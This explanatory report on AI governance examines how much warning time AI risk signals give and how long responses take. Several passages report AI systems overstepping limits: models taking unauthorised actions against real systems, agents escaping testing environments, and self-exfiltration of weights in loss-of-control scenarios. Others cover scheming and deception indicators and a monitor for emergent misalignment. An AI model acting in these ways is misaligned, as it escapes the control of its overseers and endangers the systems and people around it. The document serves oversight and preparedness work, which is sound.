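# How much warning time commonly cited AI risk signals give

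## What is a risk signal, and how is its warning time measured?

In AI safety and governance, a risk signal is an observable event or measurement that people treat as a sign of coming harm from artificial intelligence. Commonly cited signals include test scores, forecasts, spending on chips and data centres, developers' safety tests of their own models, public releases of new models, records of incidents and reports of misuse. Governments use these signals to decide when to intervene, companies use them to decide whether a model is fit to release, and researchers and think tanks use them to advise both.

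Observers do not all have access to the same signals. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the most informative signs that AI is speeding up its own development include the number and length of experiments that AI agents run inside a laboratory and the share of code they write. Those figures are proprietary, so an official outside the laboratory has to rely on published scores and announcements.

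A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers that training produces, also called weights) anyone can download, run and modify, so its developer cannot recall it. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer, who can monitor them or cut them off.

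A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer or regulator names in advance and promises to act on. Google DeepMind's version is the Critical Capability Level, or CCL. Its safety framework, as excerpted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), also describes an earlier "alert threshold", which "flags when a CCL may be reached before the evaluations are run again". An earlier threshold makes sense because testing is periodic. A model could look safe in March and cross the CCL in May, and nobody would find out until the next tests in June.

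### Four quantities and a subtraction

The trace date is the date on which the thing a signal reports first existed, whether or not anyone had noticed. The notice date is the date on which someone able to act learned of it. The closing date is the date after which a given response no longer prevents a given harm. Response time is how long that response takes from decision to effect. Then:

net warning = (closing date − notice date) − response time

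A signal with positive net warning is a leading signal for that harm and response. If the net warning is zero or negative, it is a lagging signal, which means it came too late for that response, though it may still be useful for another.

Net warning is the time people have left to decide, because response time starts at the decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) breaks an intervention into detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, and understanding and deciding have to fit inside the net warning. A ministry with a net warning of ten days has ten days to work out what the signal means and agree on what to do, which is not much time for most ministries. Automatic limits avoid this delay because they can act before anyone understands the problem, and some safeguards need no signal at all.

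Other fields have long done the same subtraction. Fire engineers compare the time available to escape a building with the time people need. In *Guidance for the Model User on Representing Human Behavior in Egress Models*, Kuligowski, Gwynne and colleagues (2016) warn that estimates of the time needed are often poor because engineers model human behaviour badly. Banking supervision is a closer parallel. In *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, a draft from the Bank for International Settlements, Drehmann and Juselius (2012) argue that a warning has to arrive at least a year and a half to two years before a banking crisis, because data come in late, policymakers watch a trend for a while before acting, and banks get a year to comply with higher capital requirements.

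That requirement changes which indicator is best. The debt service ratio, the share of income that goes to interest and repayments, is extremely precise in the last four quarters before a crisis but gets worse at longer horizons. The credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far lending relative to GDP has risen above its long-term trend, performs consistently even five years ahead. The published version, *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), keeps this ranking. The credit-to-GDP gap is therefore the better choice for a supervisor who needs eighteen months of warning.

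*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests an alarm for emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that can appear in a model after further training on narrow material. It defines lead time as the training step at which the model reached the danger level minus the step at which the alarm went off. In the 24 training runs where both happened, the alarm went off before the model reached that level in 4, at the same step in 16 and afterwards in 4. The median lead time was zero, so in a typical run, a response that took even one step would finish after the model had reached the danger level.

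The closing date is usually the hardest of the four quantities to determine, and for some harms it is final. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control of an AI system is extremely costly from those where it is impossible.

Every number in this example is made up. A developer finishes training a model on 1 January, and the model is very good at breaking into hospital computer systems. On 15 March, thieves copy it from the developer's servers without the health ministry's knowledge. The developer releases it as a closed model on 1 May, and the ministry learns from the release what it can do. On 1 February of the next year, another company publishes an open-weight model with the same ability, which criminals can use without supervision. Getting hospitals to repair their software takes 150 days. Tightening security on the developer's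 servers would have taken 60 days.

| Harm (invented numbers) | Notice date | Closing date | Closing minus notice | Response time | Net warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of the later open-weight copy | 1 May | 1 February, next year | 276 days | 150 days | +126 days |
| Theft before release | 1 May | 15 March | −47 days | 60 days | −107 days |

The same public release is a leading signal of the misuse but a lagging signal of the theft. The first result depends on how long the repairs take. If they took 300 days, net warning would fall to −24 days. The second result holds whatever the numbers are, because the theft is defined as happening before the release.

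The trace date is not used in the subtraction, but it limits how much warning earlier disclosure could give. In the example, the notice date is 120 days after the trace date. If the developer had told the ministry privately on 1 January, that report would have been a different signal, with a net warning of +13 days for the same theft.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A signal can have a comfortable lead every time it is right and still be a bad guide, because it is so often wrong. Suppose an agency watches one signal for 60 months and notes each month whether it fired and whether the harm followed (the counts are again invented):

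| | Harm followed | No harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| Signal fired | 4 hits | 16 false alarms |
| Signal did not fire | 1 miss | 39 quiet months |

This signal caught four out of five harms, but four out of five of its alarms were false. After a year or two of these alarms, an official might reasonably have stopped reading the memos.

False alarms are a much bigger problem when the event is rare. *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* gives a best case for a blood test that wrongly flags only one in a hundred clean donations. Over a year of donations, the test produces 139,000 false alarms and about 3.7 true positives. A test with a hundredth of that false alarm rate would still produce 1,390 false alarms. The catastrophes that worry AI researchers most are presumably rare too, and no AI benchmark is nearly as precise as a good blood test.

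False alarms also make later warnings less useful. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers set alarm thresholds very low to miss as little as possible, and operators who hear frequent false alarms then react more slowly or stop reacting. Better signals can reduce false alarms. *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* compared methods for anticipating COVID-19 outbreaks in US counties and counted 617 false alarms from a naive rule, about 1.7 for every outbreak, and 110 from a method that combined several data sources.

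Misses also have consequences. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* describes the 1976–77 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière, which observers later judged justified although the feared eruption never came. The failures to warn at Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019 brought lasting criticism.

How many false alarms to accept depends on the response. Updating a clinical alert costs little and does some good anyway, as *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action* points out, whereas reorganising a health service requires much more confidence. Drehmann and Juselius turn this into a formula. Let p be the probability of a crisis, R the cost of responding, C the cost of the crisis and α the fraction of C that the response averts. A policymaker should loosen the alarm threshold until the gain in the hit rate, per unit of increase in the false-alarm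 rate, has fallen to

((1 − p) / p) × R / (αC − R)

A high value calls for a strict threshold. The value rises when crises are rarer, and falls when the response is cheaper or the crisis more damaging. If p is 5 per cent and a response that costs 1 averts damage of 20, the value is exactly 1, and responding all the time, without any signal, just pays for itself. Permanent precautions can therefore be better than clever monitoring if they are cheap enough. For AI, the formula mostly helps locate disagreements, since people differ enormously over p and C.

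In the table, an alarm counts as a hit only if it leaves enough time for the response, so an alarm with negative net warning counts as a miss for that response. Some false alarms are only early. The monitor in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* raised five false positives, all in runs that later crossed the danger level. How long to wait before counting an alarm as false is a judgement, and for AI harms that have not happened yet, it can determine the whole score.

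### Estimating from past cases

Estimating net warning requires dated cases, and few exist. Drehmann and Juselius had data on 25 banking crises across 27 economies, going back to the early 1980s. AI researchers have no comparable record of severe harms. With five cases, reclassifying one changes the hit rate by 20 percentage points.

A subtler problem is that chance events can look like warning signs in hindsight. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) simulated animal populations in which births and deaths were random and conditions never got worse. Some populations still collapsed by chance. The paper examined 266 of them just before they collapsed, looking for the standard warning signs, which are growing fluctuations and a growing resemblance between each measurement and the one before it. These populations were more likely to show the signs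 than the simulations as a whole, although there had been no underlying decline to detect. A population that collapses by chance has to go through an unusual string of losses, which looks like a trend afterwards.

Someone who starts from a famous jump in AI ability and searches backwards runs the same risk. So many scores, papers and predictions come out every month that one of them will nearly always seem to have signaled the jump, while similar ones that no jump followed are left out of the sample. Boettiger and Hastings see replication as the only real solution, but nobody can rerun the history of AI. The next best option is to define which kind of sign counts before looking at outcomes, then count every time it appeared. Their companion paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), adds that even under ideal conditions there may be too little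 data to tell a warning from noise, and that analysts should measure this limit before relying on a warning.

Past data also do not record harms that people averted, so a warning that worked appears in the table as a false alarm. This happens, for example, when a developer finds a dangerous ability in testing and blocks it before release. The data therefore understate how well the best signals work. They also undercount misses, because the table omits harms that nobody detected. It is hard to say which error is larger.

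### Two earlier lists of warning signs

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) found no clear consensus on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of human control, and no common framework among governments for analysing the risk. Two attempts to list signs of this risk stand out.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone call their risk signals "canaries", after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air. An early version of the idea appeared in *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020). *Artificial Canaries* (2024), a reprint of a 2021 article, describes the method more fully, in three steps. Experts first name the milestones on the way to some transformative event. They then draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. Finally, they identify the canaries, which are milestones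 with many outgoing arrows or bottlenecks that all later progress has to pass through. In the paper's example of election manipulation, campaign operatives might name the clumsy conversation of social-media bots as their main obstacle, and language researchers would then map the advances that could remove it.

Their worked trial concerned machines that match an average adult in the abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. It drew on interviews with 25 experts from computer science, neuroscience and other fields about what machine learning still lacked, but the two authors made the map alone, and they call it "far from definitive". The map yielded three canaries: representations that separate the elements of a scene or sentence so that a system can recombine them, flexible memory, and the ability to reason about things that can't be seen, such as number or intention.

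This seems a sensible way to decide where to look, but it does not yet give warning times. The graph orders milestones without dating them, and people would have to agree on a test for "flexible memory" before its arrival could have a notice date. Cremer and Whittlestone write that the method assumes some lag between a canary and what follows, but that progress could be very rapid in some cases, and they leave timescales to future work. They also prefer a low bar for what counts as a canary, because they consider wasted monitoring better than a missed warning. A low bar is reasonable while the only response is closer attention, but much less so if the response is to halt a project.

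The other list comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) uses a method called indications and warning, which American intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. An indicator is a behaviour to watch for, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of the wrong objective) and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

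The framework has five severity levels above a baseline of zero. At Level 1, indications appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 covers consistent patterns across different deployments, and Level 4 covers widespread incidents, concealment or measurable harm. At Level 5, control has failed and corrective measures no longer work. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening.

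That gives the scale a closing date of sorts, which the canaries lack. But the levels have no durations, so a policymaker at Level 3 cannot tell whether Level 4 is a week or a year away. The upper levels also depend largely on events that have already happened. A Level 4 rating based on measurable harm comes after that harm, though it might give warning of a larger one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that at critical levels the window between detection and intervention may be too short for containment.

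Neither list came with measured lead times, and the framework's first use in a crisis did not produce any. On 6 August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* gave a Level 2 rating to a group of recent incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions against real systems. The earliest Anthropic case dated from April. Anthropic identified it in a review after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed a separate intrusion on 16 July. At least eleven weeks therefore passed between the trace date and the notice date, and the rating came about three weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure.

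## When is it too late to intervene, and how long do responses take?

The most drastic response to AI risk would be an agreement between governments to stop anyone from building more powerful systems. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines whether governments could still do this later if they decided they had to, and which developments would make it impossible. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

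The analysis assumes a particular plan. States would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing, gather AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and follow new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that lets developers do more with less computing, and verify one another's compliance. People could go on using existing models. Barnett lists fifteen pathways by which such a plan could become unworkable, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

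| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Developers or states subvert chip monitoring | States lose track of existing chips; states lose track of new chip production | |
| Limits on training | | Training spread over many small sites; failed restrictions on research | More efficient algorithms; new methods, including longer running time in place of more training |
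| Dangerous models | | | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive and spread by itself |
| Politics | AI companies' influence; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | |

Barnett defines a "catastrophically dangerous" model as one that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help build a model that could, or do either after someone modifies it. This definition is broad enough to include a model that is merely very good at AI research.

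The ratings describe each failure by itself, which makes some failures look milder than they are. Barnett also maps which failures cause others. For example, subverted chip monitoring is reversible, but it can lead directly to someone training a dangerous model, which is irreversible. In that case, the deadline for repairing the monitoring is the end of that training run, however easy the repair would have been. Similarly, states that refuse inspection can change their minds, but perhaps not in time.

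### Why a training run is easier to stop than a file

It is easier for a government to intervene before a frontier model is trained, because training requires a lot of expensive hardware. It may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, and a government that knows where they are can have them switched off. After training, the government has to control a file instead. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a cluster of a few chips can run such a model.

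Copies of a model can remain after its developer deletes the file. Developers train on many chips at once and save many intermediate versions, so copies are scattered through the hardware before the model is finished. Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem, so even a developer that had erased every copy could not prove it to a rival government. At a minimum, the authorities would have to monitor how the developer uses the model and watch for theft, and someone might have moved a copy elsewhere before they began.

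"Almost impossible to reverse" is perhaps too sweeping for this stage. A government that only wants its own developer to lock the model away can still order that, provided no copy has escaped, although other states can hardly regain confidence that the model is gone.

Release removes this option too. If a developer has shared the weights with only a small group, the authorities might still stop them from spreading further, though success would not be certain. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, there is no one the authorities could order to contain them. A released model that could also obtain computing power and copy itself without human help would be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a RAND study of countermeasures as extreme as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and a shutdown of the global internet, and doubts that even these would be enough.

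Unlike weights, chips can't be copied for free. A handful of factories make almost all the advanced ones, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. A government that has lost track of chips can look for them through satellite images, electricity use and purchase records. Barnett therefore rates lost hardware as difficult to recover, but adds that really widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible". New chips are much easier to track than chips already sold, so the chance to control hardware shrinks gradually with each untracked shipment rather than ending with any one of them.

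### Does anything warn of a point of no return?

Barnett concludes that "there are no reliable indicators before a point of no return" because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's abilities before training it, or how to measure whether a system could start building dangerous successors by itself. Governments may therefore discover a threshold only after passing it.

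There is no agreed case of governments passing such a point, so counting hits and misses cannot settle this, but we can examine what someone could see beforehand on each pathway. Release is the clearest exception to Barnett's claim, because a developer that publishes weights chooses the day and so knows in advance when it will be too late to intervene. A law could oblige the developer to tell others. The claim holds up better for training, where the data centre's owner can see a large run but not the abilities it will produce. With hardware, governments can watch the number of untracked chips grow without knowing how many would make it too late to intervene.

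So it seems more accurate to say that nobody has validated an indicator than to say that none exists. Barnett's own recommendations fit this weaker reading, since they wouldn't be worth following if every indicator were worthless. They include mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles, and possibly permanent inspectors at AI companies, like those at American nuclear plants.

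The practical advice holds either way. Barnett wants governments to put location tracking on new chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in few places and develop ways of monitoring what chips are doing. These measures delay the point when it is too late to intervene, rather than predict it. The case for them depends heavily on Barnett's claim that they cost relatively little today. Another of the proposals, restricting direct chip sales to small buyers, would be expensive for those buyers.

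### Closing dates for four kinds of harm

Most harms have narrower responses than a general halt. When the risk is misuse through open weights, it is too late to withhold the model once it has been uploaded. Hardening the targets, for instance by repairing software or screening orders for dangerous biological material, has a later deadline, which is the first serious attack. One developer's restraint does not postpone that attack for long. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate that publicly available abilities lag the frontier by "at most a few months". A hospital that learns what a closed model can do should therefore plan on having a few months at most to prepare.

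The window for intervening in a loss of control inside a developer can close much earlier, before the public has heard of the model. If an AI system copies its own weights to outside computers, containment fails permanently once a copy exists that nobody can find. Because the copying may go unnoticed, a cautious planner would set the deadline at the first day the model runs with enough access to make such a copy, which may be during testing. Intervention may still be possible after that if the copy is on rented cloud servers. Officials can order the cloud company to shut the servers down if they know which ones to target and have the legal power, though few would want to rely on both conditions being met.

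If AI automates AI research, the harm is that dangerous successors arrive faster than anyone can restrain them. A big advantage of restricting research now is that relatively few people can advance the frontier. Barnett suggests that governments could track these researchers and interview them regularly. The deadline for this approach is the day a system capable of replacing them finishes training, which may be long before the harm occurs.

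There may be no single day when it becomes too late to intervene, because automation comes in steps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes that planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. That is a sensible point at which to reconsider a forecast, but it seems late as a warning of this harm, since restrictions aimed at people would already be much less effective.

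For recurring consumer harms, delay adds to the damage but never makes intervention pointless. When a chatbot produces sexual images of real people without their consent, each person is harmed as soon as an image circulates. A later fix can't undo that harm, but it still protects people who would have been harmed afterward. The deadline for intervening is therefore different for each person, and the same complaint is a lagging signal for those already harmed and a leading signal for everyone else.

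### How long responses have taken

The chatbot example comes from early January 2026, when users of the social network X were using Grok, a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom (2026), Britain's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. xAI restricted image editing for all Grok users late on 14 January, according to Reuters' *UK presses on with Grok deepfake probe despite Musk's climbdown* (2026).

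The safeguard came nine days after the regulator first contacted the company, including any time the company spent deciding what to do. It was also incomplete. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes reports that on the morning of 15 January people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear.

The developer of a closed model can change it centrally, whereas a software patch has to reach every machine. PHP is a programming language behind some 70 per cent of websites. Whittaker (2026) recounts in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that security researchers found several worrying bugs in it in 2024, but the bugs stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 another group, working with AI, developed working exploits and told the organisation that maintains PHP. The fix came out months later, on 21 October.

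The patch came too late to stop the first attempts to exploit the flaw, which Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates to 17 October. Mass activity followed soon after the release. A site owner who learned of the flaw from the patch was already four days behind the earliest attackers. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists no official fix for PHP versions 8.1 and older, so their users have to move to a newer version. Even so, Kerner (2026) reports mass patching worldwide in *PHP2Shell explained*, and Whittaker judges that it was enough, with luck, to avert most of the feared wave of hacks.

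The two lost years are more troubling. Leaving the bugs unfixed in 2024 was reasonable given what attackers could do then. Better tools later made the bugs exploitable, and the deadline for fixing them, which had seemed indefinitely far off, was suddenly close.

Laws take longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. But its first bans applied only from 2 February 2025. The rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, were due in August 2026, but legislators have since postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, attributes the delay partly to member states naming authorities late and to unfinished technical standards.

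Amending an existing law is quicker. The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, and the EU published the final text on 24 July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* calls this pace swift. During the negotiations, legislators added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, almost eleven months after Ofcom first contacted X about the same kind of images.

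For treaties, Barnett points to the START agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. The agreements are an encouraging precedent for inspection but a less encouraging one for speed. Negotiations on the first treaty opened in June 1982, the two presidents signed it in July 1991, and it took effect in December 1994.

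| Response | Clock starts | Takes effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer restricts a feature (Grok) | 5 January 2026, regulator's first contact | 14 January 2026, incompletely | 9 days |
| Software patch (PHP) | Earlier in 2026, private disclosure | From 21 October 2026, as each site updates | Months, plus each site's delay |
| Amendment to a law (EU ban on AI-made intimate images) | 19 November 2025, proposal of the amending law | 2 December 2026 | About 1 year |
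| New law, first bans (EU AI Act) | 21 April 2021, proposal | 2 February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| New law, main high-risk rules (EU AI Act) | 21 April 2021, proposal | 2 December 2027, as now scheduled | 6 years 7 months |
| Arms-control treaty (START I) | June 1982, first talks | December 1994 | About 12½ years |

Each row is a single case, so the times are orders of magnitude at best. The table probably understates how long every kind of response takes, because it leaves out the safeguards, bills and treaties that nobody finished. Grok's developer was also under unusual pressure, with regulators in several countries watching. A developer facing an obscure complaint might take much longer than nine days.

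Even rough figures show that some responses would come too late. Suppose an open-weight model matches a dangerous closed model four months after the closed model's release. If a legislature proposes an amendment on the day of that release and moves at the EU's recent pace, it will be about eight months late. A patching campaign could be on time. A treaty that nobody has started negotiating is useful only against harms that can still be prevented many years from now, unless fear speeds up diplomacy a great deal.

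Response time also depends on what legal powers already exist. Ofcom could open a formal investigation within a week because Britain had already passed the Online Safety Act. Legislating from nothing would have taken years. The powers still had gaps, and three weeks after opening the investigation, Ofcom was explaining the limits of the Act's coverage of chatbots.

### The argument that closing dates fall later

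Narayanan and Kapoor would object to setting the deadline for intervention so close to when AI gains an ability. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from adoption by people and organisations. They argue that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, and that deployment is slow in high-stakes work. Failures there have serious consequences, regulators intervene, and organisations have to change how they work before a new tool is much use to them.

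"AI as Normal Technology" compares the adoption of AI to that of electricity. Nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station opened, electricity had hardly affected productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around it. The paper argues that AI shows a similar lag. About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

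If they are right, years can pass between when a model can do something and when many people depend on it, and small failures in that time serve as warnings. The argument is that a company that sees an AI system fail at minor tasks will not give it major ones. The deadline for intervening would then depend on adoption, and an official could watch adoption figures instead of trying to interpret every new model.

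This fits effects on employment and accidents in medicine, transport, lending and public administration reasonably well. Early users can still be harmed. The essay's example is a sepsis prediction tool that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. But such failures appear one hospital at a time, so other hospitals can learn from them before buying.

The argument from slow adoption fits misuse badly. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* uses it for labour markets but not for misuse, since an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". For misuse, the paper relies on the balance between attack and defence. It argues that defenders can use the same AI tools to find and repair weaknesses first, and have better access to their own systems. This supports the view that people can respond fast enough,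 but barely changes the date after which it is too late to intervene.

Slow adoption also offers little protection against harms that begin inside an AI company. A developer can use a new model for its own research without waiting for customers, regulators or redesigned factories. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that AI research already relies heavily on AI, and that more automation will probably come gradually. They may be right about the pace, but even a gradual change inside one company can outpace a government's response if the government learns about it late.

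Recent incidents have also somewhat weakened the argument that AI systems must prove themselves on minor tasks before they get near anything important. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) refers to cases in which AI agents from several leading developers escaped their testing environments. These agents were still at the stage where, according to this argument, failure is supposed to be harmless.

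Consumer features are a mixed case. Grok's image editing needed no organisational change and reached a very large number of people at once, so adoption gave no warning. But later harm could still be prevented, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

The two sides agree that restrictions would gain little time against models that anyone can obtain. Barnett concludes that governments must act before anyone trains such a model, while Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should put most of their effort into resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Barnett answers in effect that advanced chips are one, at least while training takes so many of them. Barnett seems right about training, and Narayanan and Kapoor about the use of finished models, which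 chips constrain far less. How long chips remain a bottleneck for training depends largely on how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing it needs.

### Two ways to depend less on warning

Deciding in advance how to respond can save time. An "if-then commitment" is a promise to take particular safety or security measures if AI reaches a capability threshold. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, compare the tests behind such commitments to tripwires. Nobody has to predict when AI will reach the threshold, because the commitment already settles who will act and how.

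Committing to a response in advance adds to net warning time by saving the days or months that people would otherwise spend deciding. It does not help anyone notice the signal sooner, and it shortens the response itself only if someone has also prepared the measures. A developer that promises military-grade security at a certain threshold, but starts building it on the day its model gets there, saves only the time it would have spent deciding.

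The promises also have weaknesses that have little to do with timing. According to Mengesha and colleagues, developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. Disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether a model has reached it, can delay the action it was supposed to trigger, as has happened in climate negotiations. A company that keeps its promise while its rivals ignore theirs may lose business. Anthropic's February 2026 policy makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its competitors. These commitments bind only developers and do not specify what a government should do when a developer reports that a model has crossed a threshold.

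The second way is to prepare responses that don't depend on predicting a particular disaster. Mengesha and colleagues borrow this approach from defence and emergency planning, and cite Britain as a cautionary example. Britain planned for the most likely event, an influenza pandemic, which topped its national risk register from 2008 to 2020. This left it poorly equipped for the slightly different threat of COVID-19, because its preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms.

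Their alternative starts from what a government must be able to do. The team collected 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. They chose scenarios that differ as much as possible, for instance in whether anyone intends the harm and whether a person approves the decisive action. They also listed 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed system. For each scenario, raters judge whether each capability applies, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects.

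The question about improvisation is effectively a net-warning calculation, because it compares how long an unprepared government would need with how long the scenario allows. In the pilot, 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated generally could not be improvised in time. The results were somewhat better for biological and cyber scenarios, because existing institutions can handle part of them. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once with no substitutes, so a government missing one of them would be about as badly off as a government with none.

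Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules tested. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright, which ranked containing deployed systems first. If this ranking holds across most rules, governments could start on both mobilisation and joint action without first agreeing on how likely each disaster is. The recommendation that needs the fewest resources is to decide now which agency would lead in each kind of crisis.

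The evidence for these results is thin. The researchers did the rating themselves, no capability had more than two raters, and 52 capabilities had none. They say the specific ranking is tentative. Judgements about what a government could improvise in an unprecedented emergency are informed guesses, and real governments vary more than the "competent government" in the exercise. The general point about preparation seems more reliable than any of the numbers, and it fits the Grok case, where the regulator moved fast because it already had the powers it used.

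Preparation still leaves some need for signals. The method shows which capabilities to hold but not when to pay for the expensive ones. Mengesha and colleagues call this omission deliberate and "a real limit". A finance ministry that cannot afford all 65 capabilities will want to know what is coming first, and it will need to check often. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s.

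## Do benchmark scores warn before an ability arrives?

A ministry that wants to check often will probably start with benchmark scores, because they are public and free to read. The scores that make the news tend to be very high, and these are the least useful as warnings. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that it can no longer be used to rank them. By then several models can already do what the benchmark measures, or can pass it some other way, so saturation is by definition a late warning.

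Saturation of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, recently gave no advance warning that AI could do mathematical research. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 98 per cent after it had already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

The early part of a score's rise is more promising as a warning. If the best model gets 3 per cent in spring and 15 per cent in autumn, most of the ability has yet to arrive. The amount of warning depends on how fast the score rises from there.

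### How many benchmarks are saturated?

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 widely used text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are approaching the highest level that seems attainable. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated.

Their measure compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a test of n questions. It divides the gap between them by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce:

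SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

saturation index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

The standard error here uses √n instead of the usual n, which keeps a few very large benchmarks from dominating the comparison. An index of 1 means the first and fifth models tie. The "high" range starts at 0.7, where the gap between them is about 0.6 standard errors. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

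The index measures only the first condition. On an invented test of 400 questions, the index is 0.79 if the best model scores 90 per cent and the fifth scores 85. If they score 30 and 25 per cent, it is 0.88, although both models get most of the questions wrong. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the index can be high at low scores, and that a new kind of model can make such a benchmark informative again. Some of the 29 may therefore be stagnated rather than saturated. Anyone watching for warnings should treat the two cases very differently, because scores on a stagnated benchmark may be about to jump, while a saturated one can't provide any further warning.

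Benchmarks can saturate within two years of release. Of those released in the previous two years, 42.9 per cent were saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old. The upward trend with age was not statistically significant.

Akhtar and colleagues found similar levels of saturation in public benchmarks and in private ones, whose questions are hidden so that developers cannot train on them, even by accident. The evidence is thin, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, but the result is what one would expect. Hiding the questions can prevent false alarms caused by memorised answers, but scores will still rise as models get better at the task.

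Larger tests were less saturated, though the formula partly guarantees this, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented problems, such as wrong answers or questions that had leaked into training data. When the research group Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, it verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

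### How much notice would an alarm have given?

Suppose one alarm goes off when a benchmark score reaches 10 per cent and another when it reaches 50 per cent. Four benchmarks have enough dated scores to estimate how much warning each alarm would have given before scores got much higher.

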